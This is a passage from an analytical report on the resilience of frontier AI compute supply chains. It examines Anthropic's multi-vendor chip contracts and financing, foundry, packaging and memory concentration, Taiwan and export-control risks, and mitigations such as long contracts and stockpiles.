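The compiler bug is the clearest example of a problem caused by using several hardware platforms. A language model gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a probability, and the server picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the TPU handles those faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely word could then disagree, and the server sometimes dropped that word. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding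 a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words returned completely wrong results for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together). Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Running several platforms caused only some of this. The routing error could have happened to a developer with one kind of chip, and the first TPU fault was an ordinary configuration mistake. But the engineers wrote that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which made it hard to see a common cause. If all the servers had been the same type, a complaint from any user would have been evidence about every server.

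The separation also limited the damage. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud, and almost no requests made through Google's. NIST expects a diverse supply base to limit damage in this way, though here the benefit came more from separate service routes than from separate chips.

The amount of testing grows with the number of platforms. A developer with five models, four configurations of each and one platform has 20 combinations to check after a software update. With three platforms it has 60, and it also has to compare the platforms with each other. Some of this work can be shared, because the same test questions can serve all three platforms.

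Large developers can afford these costs more easily than small ones. Suppose a second platform needs 150 extra engineers at $1.5 million each, or $225 million a year, and makes accelerators 10% cheaper. The developer breaks even if it spends $2.25 billion a year on compute. Anthropic spent more than four times that in one quarter. The staffing and savings figures are invented, but the engineering bill would have to be many times larger for a company of Anthropic's size to lose money on the project. A developer that spends $200 million a year would lose money even if the second vendor's chips were free.

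Even a well-funded developer that has tuned a model for TPUs needs weeks or months to get the same performance on another chip, unless it has kept both versions up to date. This work is part of the time to recover, the term used earlier for supplier failures. Minimum-spending contracts are another obstacle. Anthropic told investors that if its spending with Google falls short of the minimum, it "must pay Google the difference", with similar terms at Amazon. The original Google minimum of $114.5 billion averages about $1.3 billion a month. If Anthropic moved a month of that work to Nvidia GPUs, it might have to pay twice, unless it could use the Google capacity later or for something else.

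### Suppliers that are also rivals and investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, sell access to Claude through their clouds, develop competing models and own stakes in Anthropic. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic warned that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if others reduced, repriced or ended its access to compute.

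A supplier could usually hurt a rival without cancelling a contract, by delivering late, giving its own researchers the first chips of each new generation, or setting a high price for the next contract. Its cloud staff may also learn how fast the rival is growing from how much capacity the rival orders. These are inferences from the suppliers' incentives, and there is no public evidence that any of the three companies has treated Anthropic this way.

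Amazon and Google have financial reasons not to harm Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Google also expects at least $121.3 billion in cloud payments from Anthropic. If Google drove Anthropic out of business, it would lose a very large customer and the value of its shares. Google might still accept slower growth at Anthropic if that helped Gemini, and its shares would deter it less as its own AI business grew.

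Nvidia, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside its public offering, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. TSMC, a foundry, and Micron, a memory maker, do not appear among the contracts in the table. The shares carry no votes, so the suppliers cannot use them to elect directors who would favor their chips. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

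Suppliers have more influence over Anthropic through the terms of their financing. Under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for rent on leased chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that no draw on the notes can be paid out in cash, so Anthropic can use this credit only for Broadcom's equipment. The interest rate is normally 9% and rises to 13% if Anthropic breaches certain conditions. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and Amazon ties some of its funding to the capacity that comes online.

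Under these terms, one financial problem could affect Anthropic's dealings with several suppliers at once. If its revenue fell well short of its plans, Broadcom's interest rate could rise and Google could hold back money, while the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft stayed the same. A purchasing inventory would list these as different companies with different chips, yet the same shortfall would make all of them harder to afford. As a cushion, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit on September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, and that was before it sold its shares.

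The arrangement is risky for the suppliers too. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover up to about $43 billion of the loss. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA notes that TPUs are harder than Nvidia GPUs to lease to someone else, because fewer companies use them. The difficulty of porting software between chips therefore affects lenders as well. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund has a wider concern: if AI earns less than companies expect, falling share prices, unpaid debts and missing revenue could hit the same companies together.

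SpaceXAI is a more immediate concern. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At full delivery the contract costs about $37 billion a year, more than the average annual minimums for Google and Amazon combined. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and could need the same GPUs for its own Grok models. If SpaceXAI gave notice, Anthropic's time to survive would be about three months, plus any time it gained by freeing up capacity elsewhere.

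This capacity is the least secure part of Anthropic's supply but also the easiest to give up, because the notice period lets Anthropic leave if it finds cheaper capacity or if demand falls. By contrast, neither side can cancel Broadcom's leases unless the other defaults.

### Price, capacity and resilience

Anthropic and its suppliers give three main reasons for using several chips. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, attributed Anthropic's 2025 expansion of its TPU use to the chip's "price-performance". Anthropic has stressed the need for enough capacity to meet demand, and it says using different chips makes its service more resilient. Of these reasons, the contracts best support the need for capacity.

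Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand from customers than it could serve. It has bought from large clouds, small clouds and a direct competitor, and paid extra for short-term compute, as a company does when no single supplier can sell it enough. This also explains why its two fixed-price TPU contracts come to two and a half times its minimum spending at Amazon, which it still called its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in April 2026. Capacity that was available in the right years may have mattered more than the partnership.

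The evidence on price is weaker because the companies have redacted per-unit hardware prices in the published contracts. Competition between suppliers seems to have won Anthropic better financing. AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such support to compete with Nvidia. Developers have this bargaining power mostly before they sign. Once a developer has promised Google a minimum for seven years, a cheaper offer from Amazon is useful only for new capacity.

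Resilience depends on what the developer wants to keep running. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool. Suppose its capacity were split like the contract amounts, with 51% on TPUs, and all the TPUs stopped. The remaining 49% could still serve every customer, provided the models already ran well on the other chips. Capacity for everything else would fall from 73% of the original total to 22%, a cut of about 70%. Losing the Nvidia GPUs instead would cut it by about 44%.

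The actual split is probably different, since most of the contracted hardware has not arrived and the contract amounts cover different periods. But the calculation suggests that a developer with three working platforms could protect its current service from the loss of any one of them by diverting accelerators from training its next model. Spreading purchases protects training much less, because a developer that already uses every accelerator it can get has no spare ones to replace any it loses. A large training run is also harder to move than customer requests, which engineers can send to another chip in seconds. Moving a half-finished run requires compatible software and thousands of free accelerators joined by one network.

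## Where separate suppliers depend on the same factories

Anthropic's contracts cover accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All four companies depend on TSMC to manufacture their chips, according to *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣*, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's version of a Bloomberg story on Anthropic's prospectus. TSMC also does most of the packaging, and three companies supply the memory.

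### Four designers, one foundry

Epoch AI matches the main accelerators of 2025 to TSMC's manufacturing processes. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use 4N and 4NP, Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area, though the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.

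Buying chips made on different processes gives a buyer a little protection. A contaminated batch of chemicals on a 3nm line could ruin AMD's chips without affecting Nvidia's. But an earthquake could stop production of both, because TSMC does much of its 5nm and 3nm manufacturing at one complex in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

Contracting with a chip design partner does not give a buyer another factory. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, got about 95% of its wafers from TSMC in fiscal 2025, according to a summary of Broadcom's annual report on the website Medici List.

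The supply chains also converge at packaging. TSMC's CoWoS lines could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000.

Nvidia has reserved most of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging process. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that the company booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month in January to 125,000 in December, TSMC would process about 1.17 million over the year, and Nvidia would have about 70% of them. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts Nvidia's share at about 60%. On either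 estimate, the vendors a developer would use instead of Nvidia have to compete for the remaining capacity.

In 2025, packaging and memory were in shorter supply than wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and PCs. An accelerator designer that needed more wafers could try to outbid a phone maker, but almost all the other buyers of packaging were also accelerator designers.

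By late 2026, wafers were also in short supply. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) describes TSMC's 3nm lines as fully used. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked at a ceremony in Arizona on December 4 that he had no more wafers to share with his customers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, then took the same stage and asked him for more.

Buyers would have some warning before a factory stoppage cut off deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about eight weeks before. If only wafer production stopped, deliveries could continue for up to about four months while the remaining dies moved through packaging. Deliveries would end after about two months if packaging stopped, whether or not wafer production stopped too.

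Intel is a possible second source for packaging. Its EMIB technique joins dies with small silicon bridges set into the board beneath them, whereas CoWoS usually places a large sheet of silicon under all the dies. Alternatives have an opportunity because CoWoS is expensive and short of capacity, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026). Wccftech mentions a report that Google will use EMIB for a future TPU. Wei said in October that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A TPU packaged by Intel would still need a processor die, and Google has so far bought those from TSMC.

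### Memory, machines and materials

SK hynix had 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so revenue has become more evenly split.

Two of the three companies are Korean. Micron is American, but it makes much of its DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks, in Taiwan and Japan. A developer that recorded only Micron's headquarters would miss the exposure to Taiwan.

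HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, depends more on the foundries than earlier generations did. Each memory stack sits on a base die that controls it, and the memory makers have moved that die to more advanced processes for HBM4. SK hynix gets its base dies from TSMC. Samsung can make its own, and Counterpoint Research lists HBM4 dies as a source of demand for Samsung's 4nm process. An accelerator with SK hynix memory may therefore depend on TSMC for its processor, its packaging and part of its memory.

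Further upstream, ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make processors, and all three HBM makers use them to make memory. ASML delivers only a few dozen a year and depends on the German company Zeiss for the machines' mirrors.

Losing ASML would hurt more slowly than losing TSMC. An EUV machine lasts for years, so existing factories would keep running while new ones waited for equipment. The more immediate danger is losing ASML's engineers and spare parts, since a factory that couldn't repair its machines would gradually lose output. There is no public figure for how quickly output would fall.

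The Japanese food company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of the insulating film used in the boards under large processors, and a few Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings for EUV lithography. A buyer that moved an order from TSMC to Samsung or Intel would still depend on these suppliers, because all three foundries use the same kinds of film and coating.

### Measuring concentration

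The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures this overlap. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers, ranging from near zero for a market with many tiny suppliers to 10,000 for a market with only one. The effective number of suppliers, used earlier for Anthropic's contracts, is 10,000 divided by the index. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

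If a buyer splits its spending 60/30/10 between three vendors, the index is 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600, or about 2.2 effective suppliers. If one foundry makes all three vendors' chips, the index for the same purchases is 10,000 at the foundry level, or one effective supplier. The table gives some real examples, including a score for leading-edge chips based on Mint's figure that TSMC makes more than 90% of them.

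| What is measured | Shares (%) | Index | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented buyer, by vendor | 60, 30, 10 | 4,600 | 2.2 |
| Invented buyer, by foundry | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's contracts, by accelerator family | 51, 32, 14, 3 | 3,830 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic's contracts, by foundry | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 50, 33, 18 | about 3,900 | 2.6 |
| Foundry revenue, all processes, Q3 2026 | 75, 6, 5, 4, 3, others | about 5,700 | 1.8 |
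| Leading-edge chips, December 2026 | TSMC over 90 | over 8,100 | under 1.2 |

The general foundry figure of 1.8 understates the problem for AI because it includes older processes. It counts UMC and GlobalFoundries, though neither can make a leading accelerator.

A buyer can also use the index to estimate how much moving a vendor to another foundry would help. If the invented buyer's smallest vendor moved, the foundry score would fall only from 10,000 to 8,200, equivalent to 1.2 effective suppliers. If the largest vendor moved instead, the score would fall to 5,200, or 1.9 effective suppliers. A very small order at a second foundry barely changes the score, although it may still be worth placing for what the designer learns.

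A buyer could misread the memory score because the index measures how spread out current supply is but ignores spare capacity, and the three memory makers have almost none. The index also needs to be calculated separately for each input, because an accelerator needs all three of processor, memory and packaging, and averaging their scores would hide the worst one.

### Moving a design to another foundry

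Samsung and Intel can also make leading-edge chips, so a designer could in principle switch to one of them. But a chip's layout fits only one foundry's process, because transistor dimensions, transistor speeds and wire spacing rules differ between foundries. The engineers can usually keep the logical description of the chip, but they have to lay it out again and check that every signal still arrives on time. They also need new versions of the blocks they license, such as the circuits that connect the chip to its memory, and a vendor may not yet offer those for the other process.

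Tesla arranged for both TSMC and Samsung to make its AI5 chip, which runs its self-driving software. Each foundry needs its own version, so Tesla has paid for the design work twice. According to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026), Samsung's version had reached tape-out, the point at which the finished layout goes to the factory, by July 2026. Samsung plans to make it in Taylor, Texas, where even trial production was not due until December. Some of that wait came from delays at the factory rather than from the design.

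Broadcom similarly tells investors in its *Form 10-K* (2025) that some parts it buys are not readily available from other suppliers because of their unique design or the time and cost of redesigning or qualifying a replacement. Qualification means testing samples until the buyer trusts that the new part will work reliably for years.

No accelerator designer publishes a schedule for changing foundries, but a rough estimate is 84 weeks: 40 for the new layout, 16 for the first samples to come back as packaged chips, 12 for testing, and 16 for the first volume order. If testing finds a flaw, eight weeks to fix it and 16 for new samples bring the total to 108 weeks, or just over two years. The 16-week figure comes from Epoch AI's production lags, and the rest are assumptions. A team that had already used the new foundry would be faster.

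Under these assumptions, a designer that started the move on the day its foundry stopped would often finish too late. The foundry in the earlier example needed 52 weeks to recover, so it would be running again before the replacement chip shipped. A second design helps with a one-year stoppage only if most of the work is done beforehand.

The other foundry also needs spare capacity and a process that works well enough. Counterpoint Research says Samsung still needs to improve the yield of its 2nm process, meaning the share of dies that work, to win advanced orders. Forkast reported that Anthropic held early talks with Samsung in July 2026 about a custom 2nm chip, which Anthropic has declined to confirm. If the project went ahead, the chip would give Anthropic a source outside TSMC, but probably not for a couple of years.

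### What Anthropic says about Taiwan

Anthropic's prospectus includes a risk factor about Taiwan, and the Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the main passages. Anthropic says most of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and lists events that could interrupt it, including war, a blockade, tariffs, natural disasters and failures of power or water. It also says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, leaving Anthropic short of chips.

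Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a war is. The statement about past shortages is more informative because it describes something that has already happened.

The events on the list differ greatly in how long they would last. A strong earthquake hit eastern Taiwan on April 3, 2024, and TSMC evacuated some plants. The company reported that over 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day, though it had to scrap some wafers. This was a minor delay for most accelerator buyers. A blockade could last months, and destroyed factories would take years to replace. According to UDN, Anthropic says the effects could last for years because new plants take so long to build and qualify. UDN also cites a 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimate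 that a war over Taiwan could cost the world economy up to $10 trillion.

Anthropic writes that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere "remain in early stages and may not produce adequate compute" to reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. The record of plants outside Taiwan mostly supports this.

TSMC's first Arizona plant is the furthest along. It has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors from there. Many of Apple's chips are probably small. If they averaged 100 square millimeters, 100 million would need at least 140,000 wafers, about 4% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced in the year to August 2025. US Commerce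 Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in America were made there.

The table lists the main plants outside Taiwan that make or will make leading-edge chips, with their status in early December 2026.

| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4nm | in volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3nm | installing machines, volume production due in Q3 2027 |
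| TSMC Arizona, third | 2nm and newer | volume production due by 2030 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth | not yet dated | construction began on December 4, 2026 |
| TSMC Japan, second | 3nm | volume production due in 2028 |
| Samsung Texas, first | 2nm | trial production due in December 2026, volume in 2027 |
| Samsung Texas, second | 2nm | volume production due in 2030 |
| Samsung Korea | 2nm | shipping Samsung's own phone processors since early 2026 |
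| Intel US | 2nm class | shipping Intel's own PC processors since early 2026 |

The Arizona dates come from Trading Center and from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the Japanese date comes from UDN's account of TSMC's October investor call, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC's first Japanese plant is already running, but it makes older kinds of chip that no leading accelerator could use as its processor.

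Planned opening dates slip, and Samsung's first plant in Taylor, Texas, is about two years late. Samsung began building it in 2022 and meant to open it in 2024, according to World Journal's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. Samsung has reportedly sold the entire output of its second Texas plant, most of it to AMD, although production won't start until 2030. The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* describes the orders as mainly for memory base dies. A developer that wanted to use the second plant as a fallback would have to go through AMD or wait for a third plant.

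Korea and the US both have working 2nm-class processes, so Anthropic's phrase "early stages" may slightly understate their progress. Intel and Samsung each had a 2nm-class product on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first 2nm device, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Both products were the companies' own processors, however. TSMC had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter and Samsung 6%, which suggests that few outside customers have moved.

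Advanced packaging is the biggest gap in TSMC's Arizona production. Mint reports that TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Asia, including for dies made in Arizona. Unless another company packages it, a Blackwell GPU with an Arizona die is almost as exposed to a blockade of Taiwan as one with a Taiwanese die. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona as part of a $265 billion program with ten chip factories. Until the packaging plants open, its Arizona wafer plants mainly protect the supply of chips that don't need advanced packaging.

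TSMC also plans to build 13 new factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. The plants differ in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but Taiwan's share could stay high even as American output grows quickly.

The equivalent risk for memory is in Korea. SK hynix and Samsung together had about 83% of HBM revenue, and both make most of their DRAM there. A developer that prepared only for disruption in Taiwan could have processors from Arizona but no memory to use with them.

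### Two recent disruptions

The memory shortage shows that, even without a breakdown in production, having several suppliers gives limited protection when demand exceeds what all of them can make. According to the market research firm TrendForce, prices rose every quarter from mid-2025 as AI data centers' demand for memory grew faster than factories could increase output. By the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Shipments grew only about 4% on the previous quarter, and Counterpoint attributes most of the revenue growth to price.

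Buyers paid more as a result. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component costs for the main AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Microsoft's forecast of $190 billion in capital spending for its 2026 fiscal year includes about $25 billion (13%) for higher component prices, and Meta raised its own forecast by $10 billion for the same reason, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). Phone and PC makers were also hurt because they buy ordinary DRAM from the same companies.

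That competition also hurt AI buyers. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster, so HBM's share of the total fell. A memory maker that can earn as much from server memory has less reason to give HBM more of its factory space. Contracts for accelerators from four vendors would have helped a developer little, because each vendor had to buy its HBM from the same three sellers at rising prices.

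The shortage has lasted well over a year, and Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because major new factories won't start production until 2028. Recovery therefore takes roughly as long as building a factory. Large customers have responded by reserving capacity. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 of them covering at least half its production for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026), an article mainly about flash memory. These agreements protect the customers that sign them but leave less supply for others.

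The only sizable newcomer is CXMT of China. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, then slipped to 9%. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that it could fall further as Korean HBM4 shipments begin. A US ban on federal purchases of CXMT's chips, which takes effect in 2027, makes the company an awkward supplier for any American developer with government customers.

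The other disruption was much shorter. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take power over the company's major decisions, fearing that its technology and production would move to China. On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of them to China for packaging, so the ban also cut off parts made from European wafers.

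The halt disrupted carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico in late October and cut production in the US and Canada. China began granting exemptions in early November after a trade truce with Washington, so the near-total halt lasted about five weeks. Nexperia's European and Chinese arms were still in dispute over wafer supplies into 2026.

Unlike HBM, Nexperia's parts have equivalents made by other companies. Carmakers still had to find a substitute, test it and persuade its maker to sell to them, and many had only a few weeks of stock. AI developers were not prominent among the companies affected, but their servers contain many similar parts. Nvidia's Arizona dies, like Nexperia's wafers, are made in one region and packaged in another.

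### Export controls

Export controls can cut a buyer off from several suppliers at once, even if the factories keep running. In October 2022 the US began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China, which in practice shut Chinese developers out of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed a slower version, the H800, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US restricted the H800 in October 2023. In April 2025 it extended the license requirement to Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. A Chinese developer that had split its orders between Nvidia and AMD would have lost both suppliers within days.

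The controls also apply to upstream suppliers. Hart writes that TSMC can't make leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, so they rely on domestic foundries such as SMIC, whose best stable process is one to two generations behind. ASML has never been allowed to sell its EUV machines to China. In December 2024 the US added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions. A Chinese company trying to replace Nvidia therefore also has to replace the foundry and the memory, without the EUV machines its rivals use.

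Enforcement of US export controls has had gaps. In October 2024, a TSMC-made chip was reportedly found in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, years after the US had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Jackson (2025) reports in *TSMC* that the foundry could face a $1 billion fine. TSMC's annual report says its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the end users of its chips. AI developers have similar trouble tracing their suppliers further up the chain.

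Chinese developers have turned to domestic accelerators, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, with mixed results. iFlytek, an AI company under US sanctions since 2019, says it trains its models entirely on Chinese hardware. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend to run the finished model. The report came almost three years after the first controls, so for DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, the time to recover frontier training with a different chip, foundry and set of software was at least that long. It could still get some Nvidia hardware, though, and so had less reason to hurry.

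SMIC has benefited from the change. Counterpoint Research reports that strong local demand helped it to another record quarter in the third quarter of 2026, with 5% of worldwide foundry revenue. Chinese buyers' supply is now about as concentrated as that of American buyers. If a developer buys 60% of its accelerators from Huawei and 40% from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, and SMIC makes all of them, the index is 5,200 by designer and 10,000 by foundry. The foundry score is the same as Anthropic's, but different parties can cut off the supply.

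Policy can also reverse quickly. In December 2025, President Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. A Chinese developer planning a cluster for delivery over the next two years has to guess which rules will apply when the chips ship, so it has a reason to keep some of its work on domestic accelerators even while it can buy better foreign ones.

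## What a developer can do when there is no second supplier

For some of the parts a frontier developer needs most, a second supplier does not exist or would take years to bring in. In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to "apply compensating supply chain risk mitigations" where the market limits diversity. These are measures that lower a risk when the preferred control, here a second supplier, is not available. The passage does not list any such measures.

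The closest thing to a list of options is in NIST's discussion of SA-20, the control on custom development, which the standard reprints. For organizations that have no alternative source and choose not to build the part themselves, NIST suggests closer auditing, limits on access to source code and system tools, and protection against the deletion of files. These measures could help contain a tampered component, but they would not replace lost supply if a factory stopped production.

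The table gives a longer list, drawn from other parts of the standard and from what chip buyers have done. "Stoppage" means that production halts, "refusal" means that someone withholds supply or sends it elsewhere, and "tampering" includes counterfeits.

| Measure | Harm it reduces | Main cost | Where it has been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contracts, prepayment | refusal | paying for capacity that may sit idle | Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Broadcom |
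| Reserved foundry or memory capacity | refusal | large commitments years ahead | Nvidia at TSMC, large customers of SK hynix |
| Stockpiles | stoppage, refusal | hardware that ages in storage | Huawei before US sanctions tightened |
| Funding a second source | stoppage, refusal | duplicate design work | IBM, with Intel and AMD |
| Designing a custom chip | refusal by a chip vendor | engineers, software, a large minimum order | Google, Amazon, OpenAI |
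| Acceptance tests and inspection | tampering | staff and destroyed samples | military electronics |
| Approved makers, Trusted Foundry | tampering | fewer eligible suppliers | US Department of Defense |
| Limits on outgoing data | theft through altered hardware | slower work | proposed in the SL5 standard |

### Long contracts and reserved capacity

A fixed-volume contract reserves supply for the buyer. It helps most when the supplier would rather sell to other customers, and much less after an earthquake, because supply contracts commonly excuse sellers for events outside their control.

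The seller also needs to have secured its own supplies. Broadcom can deliver TPU racks to Anthropic only if somebody has reserved the wafers, packaging and memory that go into them. Broadcom's filings list $128 billion in purchase commitments through 2028, nearly all of it tied to Google's TPUs, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. A developer negotiating a long contract could ask the seller for evidence of such commitments with the foundry and memory makers, and record them in its inventory.

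A very large buyer can also deal directly with its suppliers' suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix that targeted 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, though this was not a binding order. Prepayment makes a reservation firmer, but a buyer that pays $3 billion up front on a $10 billion order stands to lose much of it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

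A long contract trades supply risk for financial risk. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), Anthropic can't serve its customers if the hardware arrives late, and it pays for idle computers if the hardware arrives on time but demand is weak.

Suppose long-term compute costs $1.00 a unit whether or not the developer uses it, and short-term compute costs $1.40 a unit but can be bought only when needed. Committing to one more long-term unit is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 1 ÷ 1.40, or about 71%.

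That assumes the developer can buy short-term compute. If it can't, it loses the revenue the unit would have earned. Anthropic's compute bill was 48% of its revenue in the June quarter of 2026 and 58% in the September quarter, according to Observer. In the later quarter, Anthropic therefore had about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 1.72, the same 58%. The $1.72 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, including research, so the next unit could earn much more or much less. Still, it helps explain why a company short of compute would sign contracts that look reckless to an outsider.

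The developer has to sign the contracts before it knows its demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links its improved revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware also estimates that the company's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue for the September quarter annualizes to $68 billion, so its revenue needs to grow by about half to cover those five deals, before paying for salaries or any other compute.

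Suppliers take on some of this risk. In the $63 billion financing of chips for Anthropic, Broadcom promised to cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News. If Anthropic stopped paying with $60 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe 0.725 × $60 billion − $20 billion = $23.5 billion. Broadcom had also backed an earlier $35 billion deal for up to $29 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Moody's warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period.

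Broadcom's loan to Anthropic matters for resilience because Broadcom is hard to replace. If Anthropic failed, the loss would fall on Broadcom, which also helps Google and OpenAI make their chips. Anthropic acknowledges in its own filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

### Stockpiles

Stock extends the time to survive, whatever has caused the interruption. Its price depends on what the developer stores.

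Suppose a developer installs 5,000 accelerators a week at $40,000 each and wants 26 weeks of stock. It would have to buy 130,000 for $5.2 billion. The price is invented but realistic, because the first big TPU financing for Anthropic covered roughly a million chips for $35 billion, or about $35,000 each.

Accelerators lose value in storage because newer ones do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $5.2 billion of computing power in the warehouse would cost $4.0 billion (5.2 ÷ 1.3) a year later, a loss of $1.2 billion. At 50% a year, the loss would be $1.7 billion. A single generation can improve faster than the average. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about two and a half times as many 16-bit calculations per second as the H100, announced two years earlier, though it also costs more.

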